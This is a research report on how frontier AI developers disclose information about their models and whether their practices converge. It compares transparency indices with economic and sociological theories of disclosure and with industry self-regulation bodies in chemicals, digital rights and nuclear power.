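# Convergence and Differentiation in Transparency Practices among Frontier AI Developers

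## What frontier AI developers publish, and what convergence means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry non-profit on AI safety, and two studies from 2025 ranked Forum members quite differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and the five Forum members among them ranked in the middle. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against promises they had made to the US government, and the Forum's members took the top six places.

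Both studies measure transparency, meaning public access to information about a company's models and practices. If companies that compete for the same customers and belong to the same industry body were moving towards one standard of disclosure, scores like these should reflect it. Whether they do depends a good deal on how one defines disclosure and convergence.

### The companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. No one else seems to have joined since. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six members to a US congressional committee in June 2026 in *The AI Security Landscape*. The Forum's *Publications* page, which has entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no later announcement of a new member.

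Five companies outside the Forum also matter here. xAI makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. IBM sells its Granite models to businesses. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese. The table lists the model that Wan and colleagues scored for each company, its flagship in May 2025. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

| Company | Headquarters | Model scored in 2025 | Weights public? | Forum member? |
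|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Nova Premier | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | No | Yes |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | None (declined to take part) | – | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | o3 | No | Yes |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 | No | No |
| IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Yes | No |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | No |
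| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Yes | No |

Some of the non-members are probably not frontier developers. For purposes of membership, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million to build, including all experiments. A model built on that budget is unlikely to meet the Forum's definition. Comparing members with non-members therefore partly means comparing very large models with fairly small ones.

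### What they publish

The best-known transparency document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies publish a "model card" or "technical report" that serves much the same purpose. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which Meserole cites for the finding that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Companies sometimes publish these documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was so late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

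A safety framework is a standing policy, covering more than one model, that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Wan and colleagues point out that the latest version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework at the time covered harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice also lists as a systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

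Incident reports cover what happens after release. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Threat Intelligence Report on misuse it had disrupted. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, highlight one case from it, a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In NIST's slides of the same title, from a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, incident reporting means a formal notice to a designated government body, which the public may never see. Anthropic's report is an incident report in the looser sense, a published account of things that went wrong.

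Usage policies set out who may use a model and for what. All 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored publish both of these, but they differ in what else they disclose. Anthropic earned all five available points because it also discloses how it enforces the rules, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. Meta earned only the two points that all 13 companies earned.

Companies disclose the least about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, following a template from the AI Office, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. IBM's disclosure about Granite 3.3 is the best example of how much a company can say about its data. Of the 13 companies, only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, and only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

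These documents have different readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both come from corporate sustainability reporting, argue that investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers need different information because they make different decisions, and that no single report will serve them all. Test results that a researcher finds useful probably mean little to an investor. Comparing companies is difficult because a firm can disclose a lot in one kind of document and almost nothing in another. Anthropic earned full marks on usage policy but at most three of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model.

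### Public, confidential and open

Companies also share a good deal of information privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page gives jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning as examples of what they share. Meserole says the Forum publishes some material on its website and sends other material through a private channel. Many developers, Meserole adds, also have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government.

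There are decent reasons for the secrecy, since a working jailbreak is as useful to anyone else as it is to the engineers who have to block it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes plans to share tools that the Forum considers too hazardous to release, and to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. This kind of sharing is not transparency in the sense used here, and an index of public disclosure will mostly miss it. One of the promises that Wang and colleagues examined was to share safety information with governments and other companies. They could score only what companies had published about doing so, which means a company could keep the promise in full and still score zero. They concede that a company may have no authority to publish what it has told a government.

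Openness differs from transparency. Wan and colleagues use the word to mean public access to a model, or at least to its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights can run the model, but cannot learn from them what data the developer used, what tests it ran before release or what its customers do with the product. In the 2025 index, releasing the weights earns one point out of 100.

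Developers that release their model weights score higher on average, but they differ in how much else they disclose. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclose a lot, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose rather little. Writer, a US firm that sells to businesses and does not release its weights, came second of the 13 companies. So a company can become more open without becoming more transparent, or vice versa.

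### Three measures of convergence

Convergence means that companies become more alike over time. There are three things one might track to find out whether it is happening.

- **Level:** the average score of the group. Strictly speaking this measures how transparent the companies are, and not how similar, but the other two numbers are hard to interpret without it.
- **Spread:** how far apart the scores are, for instance the gap between the highest and the lowest, or the standard deviation.
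- **Overlap:** whether companies publish the same facts.

Wan and colleagues measure overlap with the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of indicators (yes-or-no questions) on which two companies get the same answer, whether yes or no. A result of 1 means that the two have identical records. Another measure of overlap is the disclosure baseline, the set of facts that every company in the group publishes. For the 13 companies in the 2025 index, that baseline has four items out of 100: a log of changes to the model, its terms of use, who may use it and what they may use it for.

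An invented example shows how these measures come apart. Three companies face five indicators.

| Indicator | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computing power used | Yes | No | No |
| Results of risk tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usage policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of users | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

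Measured by spread, these companies are as alike as possible, with a gap of zero. But A and B agree on only one of the five indicators, so their matching coefficient is 0.2. A and C agree on three, as do B and C, so the coefficient is 0.6 for each of those pairs and averages about 0.47 for the group. Readers cannot compare risk tests across all three companies because A publishes none. The disclosure baseline consists only of the usage policy.

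Suppose that a year later each company has stopped publishing everything except its usage policy. All the scores fall to 1, and the spread is still zero. The matching coefficient rises to 1 for every pair, because both companies publish the usage policy and neither publishes the other four items. Measured by overlap, this is complete convergence, yet the public has lost six of the nine disclosures it had, and the baseline has not grown. Because the coefficient counts items that neither company publishes as matches, it should always be reported with the level.

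Real companies can also have similar scores but disclose different things. In the 2025 index, Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, yet they differ on 18 indicators. Google discloses ten things that Amazon does not, and Amazon discloses eight that Google does not.

A single year's scores can show that companies are alike, but showing convergence requires asking the same questions in at least two years. Wan and colleagues carried over only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged from the 2024 edition. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 between the two editions, and some of that fall must come from harder questions and a different set of companies.

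### What membership might explain

If the Forum's members turn out to publish more than other companies, or more of the same things, did membership cause this?

The Forum might have influenced what its members disclose. It publishes guidance on matters such as the components of a safety framework, and a company that helped write the guidance may feel some pressure to follow it. Wan and colleagues considered the stronger claim that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, and said they knew of no evidence for it.

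The difference between members and non-members could also be a selection effect, in which companies that already disclose more are the ones that join. One reason to suspect this is that the criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page require members to publicly disclose their guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models. If the Forum applies that rule before admitting a company, members will score higher than non-members on any index that gives points for such guidelines, even if no company changes its practices after joining.

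Alternatively, something else may drive both Forum membership and disclosure. Size is an obvious candidate, since the Forum admits only companies with the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Wan and colleagues observe that the members they scored use some of those resources to write policies, which raises their scores, but disclose less than smaller firms about how they build models. The type of customer may also matter. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers, and Amazon is the only Forum member in the first group. The law is another possible factor. Four of the five Forum members in the index have signed the EU's Code of Practice, but so have the non-members IBM, Mistral and Writer, so it would be easy to mistake a rise in disclosure after the Code for an effect of the Forum.

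Comparing a company's scores before and after it joined the Forum could help separate these explanations. The index doesn't allow this for the four founders, because its first edition came out in October 2023, three months after the Forum began. That leaves Amazon and Meta, which joined the month the second edition came out. By the third edition, Amazon's score had fallen by two points and Meta's by 29. But the questions had changed between editions, and Meta had also released Llama 4 without a technical report, so even these two cases provide very little evidence about the Forum's effect.

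## Theories of why competing firms disclose alike or differently

Transparency scores alone cannot show why AI developers publish what they do, but theory can narrow down what to look for. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when sellers volunteer information, and sociologists have studied why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. The classic papers are about apples, salesmen, share prices and pollution, and their conclusions differ on whether rivals should end up publishing the same things.

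### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) offers the most optimistic theory. A seller knows how good a product is, but buyers don't. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, and buyers can check any claim after the sale at no cost. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers will pay only for the smallest number that fits the label, the seller does best to state the true number.

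In the Stanford teaching slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains the argument step by step, using an example in which students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0.

1. At first only students above 3.8 report their grades. The rest average 2.9, so an employer who sees no grade assumes 2.9.
2. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by reporting. The students who are still silent average 2.45.
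3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 then report too, and the average of the silent group drops to about 2.2.
4. This goes on until the only silent student is one with a 2.0, who has nothing to gain either way.

If what economists call unravelling occurred among AI developers, every developer except the worst would publish its safety test results. Unravelling doesn't require competition. Grossman shows that even a monopolist ends up disclosing everything, because buyers compare what it discloses with what a better seller would have disclosed. Under the same argument, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

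Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a customer, and pointed out that the customer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A transparency index helps because its fixed list of 100 questions makes omissions easy to see. But it gives a company the same point for disclosing a bad test result as for disclosing a good one, so customers still have to read the results themselves to reward the better company.

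Few customers will read all of a long system card. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* facts the seller knows. The seller reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that any missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. If customers can absorb ten facts about each developer, each developer will publish the ten most favourable to it, so developers will disclose the same number of facts but often different ones.

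Customers must also be able to verify what they read. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that its model is safe resembles the doctor's claim. A score on a named test is closer to the diamond's weight, provided that outsiders can run the test on the same model. Outsiders cannot check most facts about training.

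Unravelling also fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether a withheld result was bad or inconclusive. Smith presents an older version of the idea, from the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, in which some companies have no information and companies with bad results can pass for them. Suppose that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that one company in five never ran the test. Smith's equation implies that the companies that did run it publish only results above about 0.31. If half the companies never ran it, the cut-off rises to about 0.41.

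This seems to fit tests for dangerous capabilities well, since a developer may or may not have run them, but it fits training data poorly because developers surely know a great deal about what they trained on.

### Proprietary costs

When managers clearly have the information, Smith thinks the cost of disclosing it is the likelier reason for silence. The standard model is Robert Verrecchia's, from 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure*, Zhu's (2015) summary of Verrecchia's paper, says he was trying to reconcile Grossman and Milgrom's theory with the fact that managers withhold information. Verrecchia added a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when a disclosure helps rivals, litigants or attackers.

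A simple version needs only a little algebra. Let *q* be the quality of a company's product, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Buyers pay *q* if they know it, and publishing it costs the company *c*. Buyers pay a silent company the average quality of all the silent companies. If the companies below some level *t* are the silent ones, that average is *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* must do equally well either way, so

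*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 0.2, companies with quality below 0.4 stay silent and buyers pay them 0.2. A company with quality 0.3 stays silent because it would keep only 0.1 if it disclosed. A company with quality 0.5 discloses because it would keep 0.3.

| Cost of disclosing | Companies that stay silent | What buyers pay a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
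| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

If disclosure costs nothing, the result is unravelling again. As the cost rises, silence counts less against a company, because buyers can't tell whether it is hiding bad news or has good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing. At a cost of 0.5, even a perfect company gains nothing by disclosing.

Smith's general condition is that no firm discloses when the cost of disclosure is at least as large as the gap between the best possible quality and the average. That gap depends on how much buyers care about the fact being disclosed. Very few customers would probably pay more for a model because they knew how much computing power went into training it, so the gap for training compute is tiny and even a small cost would keep every developer from disclosing it. The cost may not be small, since a rival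 could use the figure to work out how efficiently the company trains its models. The theory therefore predicts that developers will converge on not disclosing training compute.

Developers have different incentives to disclose their training data because the legal risk varies so much between them. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copyright infringement, and a list of sources would help the plaintiffs, especially if it showed that a developer had trained on pirated books. A developer that licensed its data faces little risk from publishing such a list and might win business customers by doing so.

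Verrecchia's basic model gives every company the same disclosure cost, and Smith notes that critics often object to this. If half the companies instead face a cost of 0.1 and half a cost of 0.5, and buyers don't know which are which, the same steps show that low-cost companies disclose if their quality is above about 0.46, and high-cost companies only if it is above about 0.86. About 54% of the first group disclose, compared with 14% of the second. Differences in legal exposure alone could therefore produce a wide spread in what companies publish about their data. IBM's unusually full account of Granite's training data may reflect a low disclosure cost, or customers who care more. The second explanation would also help explain the high scores of companies that sell mainly to other businesses.

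Disclosure also depends on how rivals will respond. In the models Smith surveys, a company discloses good news that will make its competitors produce less, such as a technical advance they can't copy. It tends to withhold good news that will make them produce more, such as evidence of strong demand for a product they also sell. By this logic, an AI developer would advertise its benchmark scores but say much less about the training methods that produced them or which uses of the model earn the most money.

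Zhu points out that proprietary costs can also fall over time, which might explain why managers sometimes release information late. A developer might describe how it trained a model it has retired but not how it trained the one it is selling. An index that scores only current flagship models would not count that disclosure.

### Pressure to conform

Companies may also become similar for reasons that have little to do with customers. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (2000, first published in 1983) argue that once organisations form an established field, their attempts to change make them more and more alike. They call this institutional isomorphism and describe three ways it happens. They think the state and the professions now drive it more than the market does.

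Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, above all governments. The EU, for example, requires every AI developer covered by its rule on training data summaries to fill in the same template.

Mimetic pressure leads firms to copy others when nobody is sure what works. It may explain the spread of safety frameworks, which Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. The dates are also consistent with Google responding to governments instead, because its framework appeared days before a summit in Seoul at which companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

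Normative pressure comes from the professions, through shared training and ideas of what good work looks like. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on the components of a safety framework is an example. Safety researchers who move between developers probably have a similar effect, since they bring their habits with them.

These pressures work best on things that outsiders can easily see, so companies can converge in form without converging in substance. A company can quickly copy the headings of a rival's safety framework without being able to reproduce the testing programme behind them. For example, every company in the 2025 index has a usage policy, but only some explain how they enforce it, so an index that recorded only whether a policy exists would show complete convergence.

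### Clubs and shared reputations

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) offers a reason to join an industry body, which isomorphism does not specifically provide. Potoski and Prakash developed their theory for environmental programmes such as ISO 14001, an international management standard. They treat a voluntary programme as a club whose main benefit is a good reputation, which many members can enjoy at once but the club can deny to outsiders. A company that took the same steps on its own would get less credit than a member of a respected programme.

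Companies that share a reputation have an incentive to free ride. Suppose a disclosure costs a member 1 and improves a six-member body's shared reputation by an amount worth 3 in total, or 0.5 to each member. The group gains 2, but the disclosing company loses 0.5. Each member would rather let the others disclose, and if they all reason this way, the reputation will not last. The problem is worse in a 12-member body, where each member would get only 0.25.

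Monitoring and sanctions can get members to disclose. Suppose the body audits its members, catches half of those that fail to disclose, and names or expels them, so that each one caught loses 2. A member that stays silent now loses 1 on average, while one that discloses loses 0.5 after its share of the benefit. If the body never checks, or never punishes anyone, silence is again the better choice, and companies will join for the reputation without changing what they publish.

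Companies outside an industry body can also free ride. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) stresses that environmental clubs also produce public goods, such as cleaner air, that non-members enjoy without contributing. If careful disclosure by a few AI developers makes the public trust AI in general, companies outside the body also benefit and have less reason to join.

Strict rules may also deter companies from joining. *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash's study of programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. This tension would be acute for a body of frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If it required members to list the sources of their training data, it would probably lose the companies facing the largest copyright claims. A body that wants every major developer to join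 is likely to require only what the most reluctant one will accept.

A club's rules also depend on the law around it. In *Regulation by Reputation*, Tremblay-Boire, Prakash and Gugerty argue that if voluntary programmes for non-profits fill gaps left by governments, the strictness of their monitoring and sanctions should vary with how much the law already provides. By that reasoning, a voluntary AI programme has more gaps to fill in the US, where federal law requires little disclosure, than in the EU.

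### When only a low rank hurts

A company near the bottom of a transparency index can expect bad press and perhaps questions from legislators, while one at the top gets some praise but probably few extra customers. If disclosure also has drawbacks, companies will try to avoid a low ranking but won't aim for the highest one.

Suppose each disclosure lowers a company's payoff by 1, bad publicity from scoring below 40 out of 100 lowers it by 50, and first place raises it by 5.

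| Score | Cost of disclosures | Cost of bad publicity | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| 39 | −39 | −50 | 0 | −89 |
| 40 | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| 60 | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| 80 (first place) | −80 | 0 | +5 | −75 |

The company does best at exactly 40, but in practice it will want a margin because it can't be sure how the scorers will grade its documents. It should keep adding disclosures as long as each one cuts the chance of falling short by more than two percentage points, since 2% of 50 is 1. That puts it a little above the level at which critics start to complain. The middle rank of the Forum's members in the 2025 index would fit this pattern, but also others.

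Some companies will publish nothing instead and accept the bad publicity. If each disclosure costs a company 1.5, a score of 40 costs 60, which is more than the bad publicity costs. The model therefore predicts a cluster of companies just above the punished level and a few far below it.

Critics may target whichever company ranks last on transparency, however high its score. If so, a company that doesn't mind being last, perhaps because its customers ignore such rankings, shields the others from criticism, and they need to publish only slightly more than it does. If every company minds, each has a reason to overtake the one ranked just above it, and scores will rise until one company decides it would rather be last than disclose more.

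Companies trying to reach a given score will start with the disclosures that are easiest for them. Written policies are easy for a large company with a legal department, so large companies should publish many of the same policies. Companies that find different things easy to disclose can reach the same score with different disclosures. Joining an industry body might change very little. If the body requires a member to publish a safety framework, the member gains a few points and can drop some harder disclosure without scoring low enough to be punished. Members would then have one more document in common and the same scores as before.

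### What each theory predicts

Average transparency scores will rarely distinguish between these theories, because most of them are compatible with almost any average. The subjects companies choose to disclose are more informative. If unravelling were the main force, companies would withhold information about compute as rarely as they withhold benchmark scores. If proprietary costs matter more, companies should disclose the same subjects where disclosure is harmless, withhold the same ones where it is dangerous, and differ most where their legal risks differ.

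The theories also differ on why companies that join a membership organization might disclose more than those that don't. Under proprietary-cost theory, the gap can be a selection effect, because companies that lose little by disclosing may be more willing to join. Club theory predicts that membership itself leads companies to publish more than they otherwise would, but only where the organization checks what they do.

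| Theory | Level | Spread | Content | Effect of joining a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | High | Narrow | Everything that buyers care about and can check | None, unless the body makes claims easier to verify |
| Proprietary cost | High where disclosure is cheap, low where it is costly | Wide where costs differ between companies | Benchmark scores and policies, but little on compute or methods | Small, unless the body lowers the cost |
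| Isomorphism | Rises for visible documents, less for detail | Narrows over time | The same kinds of document, with uneven substance | Members' documents come to look alike |
| Club theory | Higher for members if the body enforces its rules | Narrow among members, with a gap to non-members | Whatever the body requires | A rise with enforcement, little or none without it |
| Punished low rank | Just above the punished level | A cluster, with a few companies far below | Each company's cheapest disclosures | Little change in score, some change in content |

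## What industry bodies did to disclosure in other industries

Club theory predicts that joining an industry body changes what a company does only if the body checks on its members. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in the US chemical industry, where plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987 whether or not their owners belong to the industry's association. Most of these studies measure pollution or accidents, so they are better evidence about conduct than about disclosure.

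### Responsible Care before outside audits

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started its Responsible Care programme in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the industry knew from its own polls that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The association made the programme a condition of membership. Members had to adopt over 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

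*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

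Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than their peers. On average, therefore, membership did not indicate a clean company.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

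They also found that from 1990, when the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about two. They suggest this may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. An AI industry body with the same effect could make the whole industry more transparent but still appear ineffective when members are compared with non-members.

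The study has clear weaknesses. Its main models explain only about 5–7% of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. An AI developer that publishes a full list of its incidents can likewise look less safe than it is.

King and Lenox also raise the possibility that a shared code may act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Without a code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. If a code hides those differences, convergence would leave the public knowing less.

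Members may have gained from the programme anyway. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accidents did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

### Which companies join

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied four trade association programmes in 2003, using a sample of over 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises their findings. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the others did not.

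Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation. That seems right, because four programmes can differ in many ways. But the study shows that selection effects can run in either direction. A company might also join an AI body because it expects criticism and wants protection from it.

### After outside certification

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that members would need independent certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, preliminary draft) reports that certification began in 2005, and that every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. The auditors checked that each company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

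The final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compares members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. Because companies choose whether to join, it uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. It finds no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

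*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examines the same question for accidents. It uses data on 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms over the same years and again finds no significant effect. Because serious accidents are rare, a study like this could easily miss a moderate improvement.

The programme may have done more for safety than for pollution even before certification. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic's conference paper *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* lists it among the studies in which members improved. This would make sense because a company bears much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant but little of the cost of its pollution.

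One reason certification did so little may be that the law had come to require many of the same things from non-members. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Outside audits look more effective under the ISO 14001 environmental standard. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic, one of them by Potoski and Prakash, found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones did, even though the public could not see the audits.

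### What members had to publish

Responsible Care's managers were slow to share how individual members were performing. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash 2002) reports that at first only a consultant knew. In 1996 the board decided to give the names of lagging companies to one of its own committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code, but send the ranking only to members. Disclosure to the public was more limited, with each company required from 1998 to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress.

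The National Association of Chemical Distributors was much stricter with its members but no more open. It required on-site audits by an outside firm and expelled nine companies that refused them. It would not name the nine, and the audit reports usually stayed private. When Nash was writing, no US trade association required its members to publish the results of such audits.

Vidovic and colleagues note that the American Chemistry Council later went further and required all members to disclose environmental information on its website. This publication rule is the clearest case here of an industry body increasing disclosure, though some of the information was probably already public because of the emissions reporting law.

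Nash also describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized Responsible Care companies. Almost all of them had become more involved with their local communities and stricter with their distributors. Inside the plant, their practices varied widely. Some merely wrote down what they already did, while others put significant resources into the programme. The sample is small and includes no non-members, but the companies converged on what outsiders can see, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict.

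Trading partners seem to have had more influence than the associations did. The distributors tightened their rules largely because the chemical manufacturers that supplied them kept auditing them one by one. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners.

### The Global Network Initiative

The closest parallel to the Frontier Model Forum is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members commit to principles on free expression and privacy. Unlike the Forum, it also admits civil society groups, academics and investors. Google, Microsoft and Meta have belonged to both.

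Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit research group, scores internet and telecoms companies on their published policies in the same areas. In its 2017 index of 22 companies, the top four internet companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, all members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), according to GNI's *GNI Companies Again Top Ranking Digital Rights 2017 Corporate Accountability Index* (2017). The following year, GNI members had the seven highest scores for governance, according to GNI's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies*.

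These are GNI's own announcements, which repeat the rankings without adjusting for the fact that the four leaders were all large American companies. No independent study seems to have compared members with similar non-members.

There is also no way to check whether the founders scored higher before they joined GNI, because the first index came out seven years after they became members. Digital Watch's *Global Network Initiative* dates GNI to 2008, and the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights* dates the first index to November 2015.

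The high governance scores partly reflect an overlap between the scoring criteria and GNI's principles. The governance category gives credit for policies and oversight on free expression and privacy. Under GNI's principles, members should identify where their business puts those rights at risk, according to GNI's *Increasing Transparency on Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (2020). A company that takes the principles seriously will therefore gain points. The Forum's rule that members publish their safety guidelines creates the same overlap with AI indices.

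Members still lead, but their scores are modest. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft came first of 14 companies with 50%, ahead of Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) described the companies as stagnating and in some cases "retreating from transparency entirely". Microsoft declined to take part in that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company that leads on users' rights will not necessarily disclose more about its AI models.

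The index may have influenced companies more than membership did. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) draws on a 2018 evaluation to examine the index as a communication tool for social movements. In a post for Ranking Digital Rights about interviews with 14 civil society groups, Kogen argues that indices give activists resources to get their case heard. On this account, a score matters once someone turns it into a story the public cares about.

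Kogen's full evaluation of Ranking Digital Rights also drew on representatives of 11 companies and concluded that the index had clear influence, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). But the evaluation relied on the accounts of people involved and had no comparison group of unranked companies. Companies also rarely reveal why they change a policy, and they usually have several reasons. The finding still matters for AI because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) cites Ranking Digital Rights as a leading example of the method it uses. An index puts pressure on companies whether or not they belong to an industry body, so it could raise the scores of both members and non-members without the body's help.

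### A strong body that publishes little

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants and rates them, but keeps the ratings confidential. When King and Lenox were writing, it had twice chosen to show an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The regulator then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

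In a 1994 book, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked: there were fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Commission could punish any company that ignored INPO. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

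INPO puts pressure on its members without telling the public much. Confidentiality may even help, because operators have less reason to hide problems from inspectors who won't publish them. If AI developers set up a similar body, their conduct might improve while their transparency scores stayed the same.

### Which features went with change

| Body | Who checks members | Pressure on members | Effect on conduct | Made public |
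|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Mostly themselves | Persuasion by peers | No faster fall in emissions, but possibly fewer accidents | From 1998, progress on at least one goal |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of certification | No discernible effect of certification | Environmental information |
| Chemical distributors | Outside auditors | Expulsion | Not measured | No names or, usually, audit reports |
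| INPO | Its own inspectors | Referral to the regulator | Lower accident risk, according to Rees | No plant ratings |

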